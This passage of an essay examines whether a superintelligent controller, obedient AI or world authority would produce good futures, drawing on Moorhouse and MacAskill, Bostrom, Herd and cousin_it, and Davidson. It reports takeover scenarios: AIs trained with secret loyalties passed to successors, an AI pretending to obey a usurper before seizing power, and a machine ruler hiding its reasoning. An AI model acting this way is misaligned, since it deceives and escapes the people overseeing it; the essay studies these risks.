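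Much of the disagreement is about how different goods combine. Suppose happiness, freedom, knowledge, variety and fairness matter equally, and a future gets an invented score from 0 to 1 on each. If value is the sum of these goods, the future's share of possible value is the average of its scores, whereas if value is their product, the share is the product of the scores.

| Future | Share if value is a sum | Share if value is a product |
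|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all five | 95% | 77% |
| 0.77 on all five | 77% | 27% |
| 0.95 on four, 0.05 on freedom | 77% | 4% |
| 0.95 on four, 0 on freedom | 76% | 0% |

A controller that neglects freedom loses less than a fifth of the possible value if the factors are added, but nearly all of it if they are multiplied. If they are multiplied, a controller that did equally well on every factor would need to score at least 87 per cent on each of five factors to achieve half the possible value, or 97 per cent on each of 20.

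In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argued that a future's value is plausibly something like the product of several factors. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a future of happy, varied beings who had no freedom. Similarly, severe depression can ruin a life in which everything else is going well. Their simplest model multiplies five factors, each drawn independently and at random between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03 and the best in a thousand about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as that one.

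The collapse depends on what a score of zero means. If a world without variety would still have half its value, its factor for variety should never fall below 0.5, so losing variety could at most halve the world's value. Multiplying the scores is most convincing for things without which nothing else would matter, such as whether the inhabitants are conscious. For freedom or variety, the truth probably lies between the two columns.

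### Demanding and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill tested the idea on a future that would delight most people, which they called "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with no war, little suffering even among animals, and a restored natural world. They asked whether this future would achieve at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach, counting extinction as zero.

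Such a future could fall short in ways its inhabitants never noticed. It might be far smaller than it could have been. No choice is safe on every reasonable view. People might own conscious digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose control of society to minds that did not share human values. If only conscious experience matters, rich and varied lives might waste resources that could have produced far more happiness, but if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a universe full of blissful machines would lose nearly everything of value.

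How much a near miss costs therefore depends on the moral view.

| Moral view | Could a near miss still achieve most of the value? |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use | No. Even a perfect Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Probably not. Humanity's share of a vast universe is so small that the limit hardly matters |
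| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and good and bad count separately | Only if almost nothing bad remains |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and bad is subtracted from good first | Yes |

The third view is surprisingly strict. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the limit on good. If the view treats bad symmetrically, one star's worth of misery reaches half the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars that devoted one part in 10^22 of its resources to misery would then achieve at most half the possible value.

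Only the last view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill found it implausible. It implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of joy, would become a mostly great future if someone added a single common-sense utopia. But the view that value grows with resources ranks a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that harder to believe, so dismissing the easygoing view seems too quick.

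Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that the different views assign to a future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on each of two others. Equal confidence in all three makes it worth about 0.53. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill showed that other ways of comparing the views can reverse the choice between a safe option and an ambitious one.

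These differences can decide whether people should accept a controller. Suppose a machine has a 30 per cent chance of getting its aims exactly right, a 50 per cent chance of neglecting one of the five factors, and a 20 per cent chance of producing a worthless future. On the scores in the first table, its expected value is about 69 per cent of the maximum if value is a sum of the factors, but only 32 per cent if value is a product. If a world without a controller is worth 40 per cent, the machine is the better choice only if value is a sum.

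But anyone who thinks value is a product of several factors must judge a world without a controller the same way. Its value would probably fall too, since rival states could also neglect something essential. The fragility of value is an argument against a controller only if the alternative is more likely to get everything right.

A machine that deliberately looks for humanity's considered values may have an advantage here. Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. Bostrom thought the design did not have to be perfect, since a superintelligence with sound foundations would gradually repair its own flaws. This argument is strong when the machine has overlooked a value that people would notice on reflection, but weak when the procedure itself is faulty, such as a bargaining rule that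 gives control of the future to a spiteful minority. The machine would then be using the faulty procedure to check its own work.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a precise version of this condition, called Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside those two groups.

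The paper rejects Dichotomy, partly because of what it would mean for a world government. In one example, such a government would remove a 1 per cent risk that terrorists would kill everyone with engineered diseases, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent through greater authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. Maxipok implies that this government is worth creating, although the expected value of the future is 99 per cent of its potential without the government and only 95 per cent with it. The government would be worth creating only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. It would meet that condition if it removed the whole of the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe that Ord estimated for the next hundred years.

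One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and pursue it. The paper answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it in order to keep his present preferences.

A better defence is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times as valuable as a typical good one. If so, a future that misses the best use is almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it is. Some people report experiences they value far more than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

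Other evidence points the opposite way. Perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and there are signs that pleasant feelings behave similarly. *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that even though nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless, it does not follow that nearly all *likely* ones are. Working cars are rare among the possible arrangements of metal, but General Motors still makes them. The paper leaves open whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest.

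Its main reply is that different groups may divide the resources. If 30 per cent of the galaxies belonged to people who pursued the best use of them, the future could have about 30 per cent of its possible value, even if everyone else's galaxies were nearly worthless. Value would then add up across regions, even if the value within each region was a product of several factors. The reply is weaker if a single controller imposes one plan everywhere. A machine following extrapolated volition might allow division, since it is supposed to leave people free where their wishes differ.

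### Ruling people who adapt

Even with the right aims, a ruler needs to know what its actions will do. Trivedi and colleagues argued that the usual way of building AI leaves it badly prepared for this. Developers train a system on a world that does not react to it, then release it among people, institutions and other AIs that do.

The usual model assumes a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a turns situation s into situation s′. Once the system acts on a policy π, others adjust to it, and the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). Data collected beforehand describe the old probabilities. The harder the system exploits patterns in those data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the patterns disappear. Trivedi and colleagues thought greater capability could make this worse.

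In one of their examples, radiologists who work with an AI lose some of their skill and miss more of the errors that the AI also misses, while the AI learns from their agreement. A machine ruler could similarly take people's approval as evidence that it had understood their values, when they had merely lost the habit of judging for themselves. Yudkowsky saw a related difficulty in that the machine must predict what people will come to value in a future it is helping to shape. He was still looking for a way to keep that calculation from becoming circular.

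Prediction is still possible when people adapt to it. Suppose that a proposal would win 70 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast lowers the result by a quarter of a point, because supporters see less need to vote. A forecast of 70 per cent would produce a result of 52.5 per cent, but a forecast of 56 per cent would produce exactly 56. As long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true.

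To find it, the ruler must know how strongly people react, which records from before its rule may not show. It could learn this from small, reversible trials. Trivedi and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to systems whose designers assume a static world, and a superintelligence need not assume that. A ruler that set only a few background rules would also have less to predict. But some situations have several stable outcomes, some much better than others. Even a ruler that correctly foresaw all of them could still need people's help to choose among them.

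A sufficiently powerful machine could get round the problem by stopping people from adapting. Its forecasts would then be accurate because people would not be free to act against them.

### The right to rule

Trivedi and colleagues also argued that coordination depends on legitimacy. People take part in markets and obey laws while they see them as broadly fair, and may resist, evade or withdraw from arrangements that give them no meaningful say. This is a strong practical objection to a ruler that needs cooperation. It would matter less if the ruler's army and workforce were loyal machines, but the ruler would still have a duty to justify its rule to the people it governs.

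In his essay *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Boaz Barak rejects AI dictators "benevolent or otherwise." He was responding to Anthropic head Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Barak likened this to a parent managing children. He argued that no single entity, not even a well-behaved AI, should be in charge, and that a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process. He wrote that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, though its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses.

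Barak accepts that the risks of AI are real, but thinks trying to achieve perfect safety would fail and deprive people of their liberty. His historical argument shows why a country should not rely on the virtue of its rulers. It is less helpful on whether checks and balances could contain a weapon that any small group could use to kill everyone. That danger is the main reason for considering a world controller, and Barak does not estimate its size in his essay.

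Yudkowsky answered the charge of dictatorship by arguing that humanity would keep control of its destiny, because the machine's decisions would come from people's own volitions. He argued that as people became wiser, their actual votes would increasingly match their extrapolated wishes, and direct voting could take over.

His own example shows the problem with this. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a machine could be an exception because it could extrapolate far more reliably. But correctly predicting that someone would eventually consent is different from having their consent now. He also guessed that the machine should neither argue with people nor show its reasoning, for fear that they would stop inventing their own philosophies.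 People would then have no way to tell a faithful extrapolation from a mistaken one.

The founders could reduce the problem by letting everyone vote before the machine is switched on, and by requiring it to seek fresh consent at intervals. This would give up some of the machine's advantage, since voters might reject what they would later have welcomed. It might still be worth doing for the sake of the outcome alone. If people's lives lose most of their value without self-government, a ruler that provided everything else would produce a future like the third row of the first table, worth perhaps 4 per cent of what was possible.

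## One person or a small group commanding superintelligence

Builders who cannot work out what humanity would want on reflection could settle for a simpler machine that obeys its owner. Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) starts from the belief that people can build AIs that follow both the words and the intent of their instructions. It adds that this would not guarantee good results, which would depend on who gave the instructions.

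A person who commanded an obedient superintelligence would be far above Bostrom's capability threshold. By explaining the long-term risks of each decision, the superintelligence could also supply much of the wisdom Bostrom assumed, but only if the person asked and listened. Whether that person could be trusted would then depend mostly on their character and on whether power changed it.

### Ruling without followers

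Rulers and people trying to seize power have always depended on supporters who could desert them. Soldiers have often refused to join coups. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could use it to replace everyone who might refuse.

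Machines could be openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a country with a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots may then obey an illegal order. The head of an AI company whose researchers are already AIs could also tell them to build secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would do the same to its successors until some controlled weapons. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as a human brain, and all of them could work on strategy, hacking and new weapons for one person.

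That person would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If the country led the world in AI, its new ruler might go on to dominate every other country.

Davidson and colleagues explained how such a coup could happen but made no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. They recommended auditing AIs for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accepted this but thought some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could stop them from planning a coup at all. They also pointed out that the AI might only pretend to obey the usurper, then take power for itself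 after the coup.

### The case for secure power

Two writers on the online forum LessWrong, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated what an all-powerful human ruler would do. They exchanged drafts privately and revised them about ten times over a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's. They still disagreed when they both decided to stop and publish the result, *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (2026).

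Herd argued that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape how they behave and, over time, who they become. Rulers so far have lived in terrible circumstances. Rivals might kill them and their families, advisers lied to them, and everything they gave away left them with less. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could learn the truth by asking. The ruler could also make everyone richer than a king with a single instruction, while giving up almost nothing.

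Herd therefore thought that competition for power corrupts, rather than power itself, and that "secure power probably purifies". He expected that over decades or centuries of safe reflection, helped by an honest adviser, a mostly good person would drop grudges and prejudices that did not fit the rest of their values. The same process would make a sadist more consistently sadistic. In a longer version of his statement, he put the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99 per cent and, for the people most likely to gain control, the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10 per cent. He stressed that he was very uncertain and that it would be safer not to build such an AI yet.

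These figures leave almost no probability for merely mediocre futures, partly because Herd counted a future as good if, roughly, its inhabitants and thoughtful people today would approve of it. He allowed that a ruler might keep a large share of all resources for pet projects. On the more demanding moral views that Moorhouse and MacAskill described, a future could meet Herd's definition and still lose nearly all of the achievable value.

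### The case for expecting terrible outcomes

cousin_it replied that an overlord with powerless subjects would be new in history, but not entirely new. Subjects have usually fared worse when power over them was more absolute and less accountable. His main example was King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Since the ruler was the same man, cousin_it concluded that the difference in power mattered more than anything else about him.

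An overlord with AI would not need forced labour, but people who are useless to the powerful are also in danger. The early United States did not need Native Americans, and they fared no better than forced labourers. cousin_it then imagined a ruler so rich that keeping some favourite creatures would cost nothing. Existing humans are imperfect and might not be the favourites. The ruler could design new creatures, or keep a few people and discard the rest.

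A ruler who sincerely wanted to help everyone could still impose an ideology or a religion, for instance by forcing gay people into conversion therapy. A wise AI adviser might object, but cousin_it expected rulers to refuse any AI that second-guessed them, and cited the US government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI. Keeping company with a flattering AI might gradually lead the ruler to see other people as less important or less real. If several rulers competed, the winners would probably be those who devoted the fewest resources to ordinary people.

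He preferred many people owning AIs to a few overlords commanding them, and noted that British India had repeated famines that killed millions, which ended after independence. The example is good evidence that accountability helps prevent famine, but independence alone is not enough, since China was independent when it suffered the worst famine of the twentieth century. Like Herd, cousin_it would rather that nobody built powerful AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

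In the comments, Herd and cousin_it traced part of their disagreement to scarcity. Herd assumed that a tiny share of a vast economy would give everyone a wonderful life. cousin_it answered that competition can consume any amount of resources, so there would never be plenty to share. This objection is serious if there are several overlords, but weak against a singleton because it has no competitors. The remaining dispute about a single ruler is over the ruler's character.

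One reader questioned whether the ruler would ever do the reflecting that Herd relied on. Moral growth often comes from hardship, and a ruler with every comfort might be like a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. The ruler might also make some other strange request first, such as a change to their own mind, that closed off reflection for good. If the yearly chance of starting serious reflection is *r* and the yearly chance of closing it off is *c*, the chance that reflection comes first is about

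r/(r + c).

With *r* at 1 per cent, that is 80 per cent if *c* is 0.25 per cent and 33 per cent if *c* is 2 per cent. Having centuries to think does not help, because both outcomes have the same time to occur. Herd replied that the ruler need not change, since anyone who cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than their suffering could tell the AI to make life better. That seems right about comfort and health, but it is less convincing about freedom, because the ruler would have to give up some control to provide it.

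### Power in the laboratory

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 162 business students in Switzerland acted as leaders, each with the power to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room. One choice gave the leader 50 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth choice, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader gained at the followers' expense.

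| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three choices | 39% | 61% |
| Four choices | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed taking from followers. Among leaders who had not endorsed it, 47 per cent of those with little power never took from followers in the later rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

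These leaders were not generous, even though they had nothing to fear from followers who could neither answer back nor identify them. But the experiments changed the leaders' temptation as well as their power. The fourth choice tripled what a leader could gain, and when there were three followers, each lost only a third as much, which may have made the choice feel less harmful. The leaders also wanted the money, whereas someone who owned a galaxy would have little use for a subject's wages.

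Other experiments give a more mixed picture. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. Power increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, when others could see it, and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, although the margin of error for the reduction just includes zero. Only 23 of the 106 results bear on this comparison. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 140 people, similarly found that the effect of arousing people's desire for power depended on whether the experimenter was there to watch them give.

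An absolute ruler wouldn't need a good reputation, because they would need nothing from others, but they might still want to be admired. Herd thought this desire would encourage good government, because the simplest way to earn people's good opinion is to make their lives better. But he conceded that the ruler could have the AI make everyone admire them, which would be easier.

Some evidence supports Herd more directly. Donald, Bradshaw and Ryan (2021) combined 167 studies with 75,546 participants and found that people who feel free to choose their own actions tend to be more helpful, while feeling controlled is associated with antisocial behaviour. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* describes a meta-analysis of 471 studies in 60 societies. However, feeling free is different from having power over other people, and the effect of wealth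 was small.

Herd also wrote that people who give exactly nothing to strangers are rare. In dictator games, where one player decides how to split a sum with another, about 20 per cent of players give nothing, according to the summary in *Altruism by age and social proximity*. That is more than Herd's claim suggests, though these players would have lost money by being generous, while Herd's ruler would hardly notice the loss. All of this research also concerns ordinary people in mild situations, so it can't show what decades of unlimited power would do to anyone.

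### Who ends up in charge

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) summarises a review, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies. The review found that power amplifies people's emotions and the traits they already have. If so, the choice of ruler matters more than how ruling changes that person.

The people most eager for power may handle it worst. In an experiment, Mead and colleagues (2018) told some participants that they would be the boss in a group task and others that everyone would have equal control. Becoming the boss made people more narcissistic only if they had high testosterone. Mead estimated that about 85 per cent of the sample were unaffected, but said the rest are the people who most want power and are most likely to get it (PsyPost, *Testosterone increases narcissism corruption among power study suggests*).

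Herd answered that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. *How norm violations shape social hierarchies* provides some support for this. It combines 14 studies with 1,704 participants and finds that higher-ranking people are less willing than lower-ranking ones to give power to those who break rules. This filter would not work against an AI-enabled coup, because the usurper would not need anyone to grant them power. Many decent people would refuse to seize the world even if they could. Herd thought they would overcome their scruples if their AI told them that the alternative was disaster, but ruthless people would not need to be persuaded.

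Dictators seldom take personality tests, so evidence about their traits comes mostly from biographers and people who met them. Herd guessed that less than 1 per cent of humanity is sadistic towards most others, and that such people are overrepresented in power. If 1 per cent of people are sadistic, the chance that a usurper is sadistic is about 3 per cent if sadistic people are three times as likely as others to seize power, and about 9 per cent if they are ten times as likely. Herd's range of 1–10 per cent therefore runs from no selection for sadism to very strong selection, and nobody has measured how strong the selection is.

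A usurper might also resent not being respected. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports two small studies, with 78 and 142 participants, in which powerful people who lacked others' respect were less helpful than powerful people who were respected. Respect made no such difference among people without power.

### Malice, ignorance and greed

Herd believed that past dictators did most of their harm through incompetence and greed, and that a superintelligence would fix both. He estimated that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though the figure depends on how one counts deaths that rulers accepted but did not want. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production and appeared to succeed, but only because farmers slaughtered their dairy cows and breeding animals, which ruined production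 in the following years. A competent and honest adviser would have warned against the scheme.

The estimate may fit Mao's China, where tens of millions starved after 1958, but it does not fit Nazi Germany, which murdered six million Jews as a deliberate policy. Ignorance and malice are also hard to separate from a third cause, indifference to people who get in the way. When Marshal Peng Dehuai criticised Mao's policies in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and China went on exporting grain during the famine. Mao was badly informed partly because he punished people who gave him better information. A ruler with the same habits would tell the AI to stop criticising his policies.

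As Herd pointed out, much of Leopold's cruelty came from greed for the Congo's rubber. His rule is therefore weaker evidence than cousin_it thought for the claim that a difference in power alone leads to abuse. Leopold had to surrender the Congo in 1908 after campaigners exposed the abuses there, but exposure could not force out a ruler whose army and economy were machines.

People already have almost unlimited power over animals. They spend heavily on their pets, and they keep billions of farm animals in poor conditions because it makes meat cheaper. The animals are about equally powerless in both cases, so affection and cost must account for much of the difference. This favours Herd, whose ruler would have the resources to be kind to everyone. But people have bred pets for thousands of years to please their owners, which is close to what cousin_it feared an overlord would do to humanity.

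History is a poor guide to this case because every past ruler needed subjects and was vulnerable to death, overthrow and bad advice. A ruler free from fear and falsehood should be kinder, as Herd argued, but one who doesn't need subjects should care less whether they thrive. Even harsh kings had to keep most of their peasants alive to collect taxes. Anyone who doubts, because of these differences, that a secure ruler would behave like past tyrants has equal reason to doubt that the everyday decency of people with little power would survive absolute power. cousin_it treated history as an upper limit on how good people are by nature, but it cannot set that limit if fear and scarcity made past rulers worse than they would otherwise have been.

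### One project far ahead

A single AI project could gain this kind of power without planning a coup, by getting far enough ahead of everyone else. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compared such a project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. He wrote the essay as a deliberately one-sided statement of the dangers, but accepted that a single project might still be the best option.

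Cotton-Barratt's explanation of why power corrupts is nearly the reverse of Herd's. Herd thinks pressure from other people has mostly made rulers worse, whereas Cotton-Barratt thinks people are good partly because others reward kindness and punish cruelty. Since it is hard to hide one's real motives, becoming a better person is often easier than pretending to be one. Someone with enough power no longer feels this pressure and stops hearing criticism, so their selfish desires can grow.

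Cotton-Barratt and Herd can both be right, because they describe different pressures. Rivals who threaten to kill a ruler encourage brutality, while friends and colleagues who expect fairness encourage fairness, and absolute power would remove both pressures. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that an absolute ruler would at least no longer need to do unethical things to gain power. In the helping experiments, powerful people helped more when others could see them, which fits Cotton-Barratt's account better than Herd's.

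Cotton-Barratt also doubted that a project would give up its power once the danger had passed. Keeping control leaves every option open, so there will always be a reason to delay handing it over. Even if the project used its power kindly, everyone else would live at its mercy, which he thought bad in itself, as slavery is bad even under a kind master.

### Human and AI takeover compared

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, tentatively leans towards the view that a human ruler would be worse than a rogue AI. People who work on alignment often assume the opposite. Davidson thought the AI models of the time were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely.

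The comparison, however, is between a human and an AI that would each seize power. Both are probably worse than the average for their kind, and this selection may lower the AI's expected moral quality more because AI values are more uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that moral quality follows a bell curve in each group. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −2 seize power. The average human who seizes power then scores about −2.4, and the average AI that does so scores about −3.6, even though AIs as a whole have the higher average.

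Davidson then corrected this picture, pointing out that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules and for other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI with good goals might still fail to learn restraint. Suppose the same shares of humans and AIs seize power as in the earlier illustration, but willingness to seize power correlates with bad values at 0.7 in humans and only 0.3 in AIs. The average human usurper now scores about −1.7 and the average AI usurper about −0.4. The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly this willingness correlates with bad values in each group, and nobody knows this for AIs.

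Davidson also worried that a human might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI would be less likely to do, or make enormous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid. A human who followed an AI's advice would avoid those mistakes too. But Davidson admitted that future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, which could leave them with goals worthless to humans.

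Readers discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong raised the danger of extinction. They argued that trained AIs often pursue unintended goals, many of which would leave no place for people, while almost no human wants everyone dead. One reader answered that Hitler spared his supporters because he needed them, and that he might have killed over 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. Another thought that survivors would still matter greatly, because a bad world with people in it could improve.

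This last point is sound if the ruler can die or change their mind, but weaker if AI preserves the regime forever. A rogue AI seems more likely to end humanity or leave the universe empty of anything people value, and a human ruler more likely to cause suffering deliberately. The AI is therefore the greater danger if extinction is the worst outcome, but the human may be if a future of torture would be worse.

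### Rule by committee

Herd thought a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. If the AI served the average of the members' wishes, one sadist's desires would count for little. How much this helps depends on the group's rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the group has nine members, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being cruel.

| How the committee can go wrong | Chance |
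|---|---|
| One cruel member is enough, because any member can seize sole control | 37% |
| A majority must be cruel | About 1 in 30,000 |

A committee is therefore either far safer than one ruler or far more dangerous, depending on whether its members can overthrow each other. Davidson and colleagues warned that after a coup, the leader could replace even their closest allies with loyal machines. For this reason, Herd's proposal requires an AI that no member could use to win a power struggle. The members would have to build this into the AI before any of them could take control of it. Cotton-Barratt added that nobody should have much say over who else holds power, since anyone who did could end up controlling the whole institution.

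The figure of 1 in 30,000 also assumes that the members' characters are unrelated. Committees rarely form that way, because founders choose people they trust. If there is a 3 per cent chance that a cruel founder picks like-minded colleagues, the chance of a cruel majority is at least about 3 per cent, roughly 900 times the 1 in 30,000 estimate. Choosing members from different countries and by different methods would reduce this risk more than adding seats.

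A committee would also restore some of the social pressure that Cotton-Barratt thinks keeps people decent, but its members would feel that pressure mainly from one another. Herd observed that Russian nobles lived among other serf owners, which made it easy to persuade themselves that serfdom was just. Nine rulers with the same interests could convince each other in the same way. Requiring unanimous consent might prevent most cruel acts, but it would also let a single member block any reform.

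### When a small chance of cruelty decides the matter

Even a very good chance of a decent ruler may not be enough. Let the best achievable future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. Suppose that a ruler has a 95 per cent chance of being decent and producing a future worth 0.5, and a 5 per cent chance of being cruel and producing one worth −10. The expected value is

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.025.

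This is slightly worse than an empty universe, although the ruler is nineteen times as likely to be decent as cruel. The next table shows how bad the cruel future must be for the expected value to fall to zero.

| Value of the decent ruler's future | 1% chance of cruelty | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −49.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | −9.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

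A value of −10 requires misery to count about ten times as much as happiness, since the cruel ruler would have no more resources than the best possible one. Many people would reject that assumption, but the bottom row does not depend on it. If value grows with the resources put to good use, a decent ruler who spent 1 per cent of everything on other people and the rest on worthless projects would produce a future worth 0.01. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a cruel ruler who spent a fifth of everything on torment, the expected harm would outweigh the expected good, even if misery and happiness counted equally.

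A cruel ruler might not go so far. Someone satisfied with tormenting a few enemies would do almost no damage on this scale. If cruel rulers devoted no more resources to harm than decent ones devoted to kindness, the gamble would still have a positive value. The danger is that a cruel ruler would do more harm as their resources grew, while a decent ruler would lose interest in other people after making them comfortable.

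An empty universe is also a low standard for comparison. If the alternative to the ruler is worth 0.2, a decent future 0.5 and a cruel one −10, the probability of a decent future must be about 97 per cent to break even, which is within Herd's range of 90–99 per cent.

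## A world authority with limited powers or a limited term

An absolute ruler needs so much trust because nobody can restrict the ruler's actions or end the rule. People might safely accept a less trustworthy world authority if it had only one task, or if it had to give up power after a fixed time. Such an authority could still be a singleton, since Bostrom allowed for one that enforced a few background conditions and left everything else alone.

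### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for an authority that only prevents disasters. The paper returns to his comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball through luck, not care.

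Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had realised that a bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery. He could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In what Bostrom called the optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the loss of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries and executing people on the spot for keeping them.

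The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is how the world is now, has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
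- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. He distinguished four types of vulnerability.

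| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear weapons | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming several times stronger than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
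| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful goes ahead |

### Policing and governance

Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and thought two of them unpromising. Stopping all technological development would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Slowing only the dangerous technologies makes more sense, and he recommended it. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. He guessed that halving the number of destructive people (the "apocalyptic residual") might reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them a new weapon would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of the four powers of ten between one and 10,000, halving the residual,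 a drop of 0.3 powers of ten, would prevent disaster in about 7.5 per cent of cases (0.3 divided by 4).

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrated very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which pass anything suspicious to human officers. The officers can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimated that the scheme would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For governance, he imagined an institution with the power to order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and to inspect states as intrusively as necessary. It might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state broke the ban.

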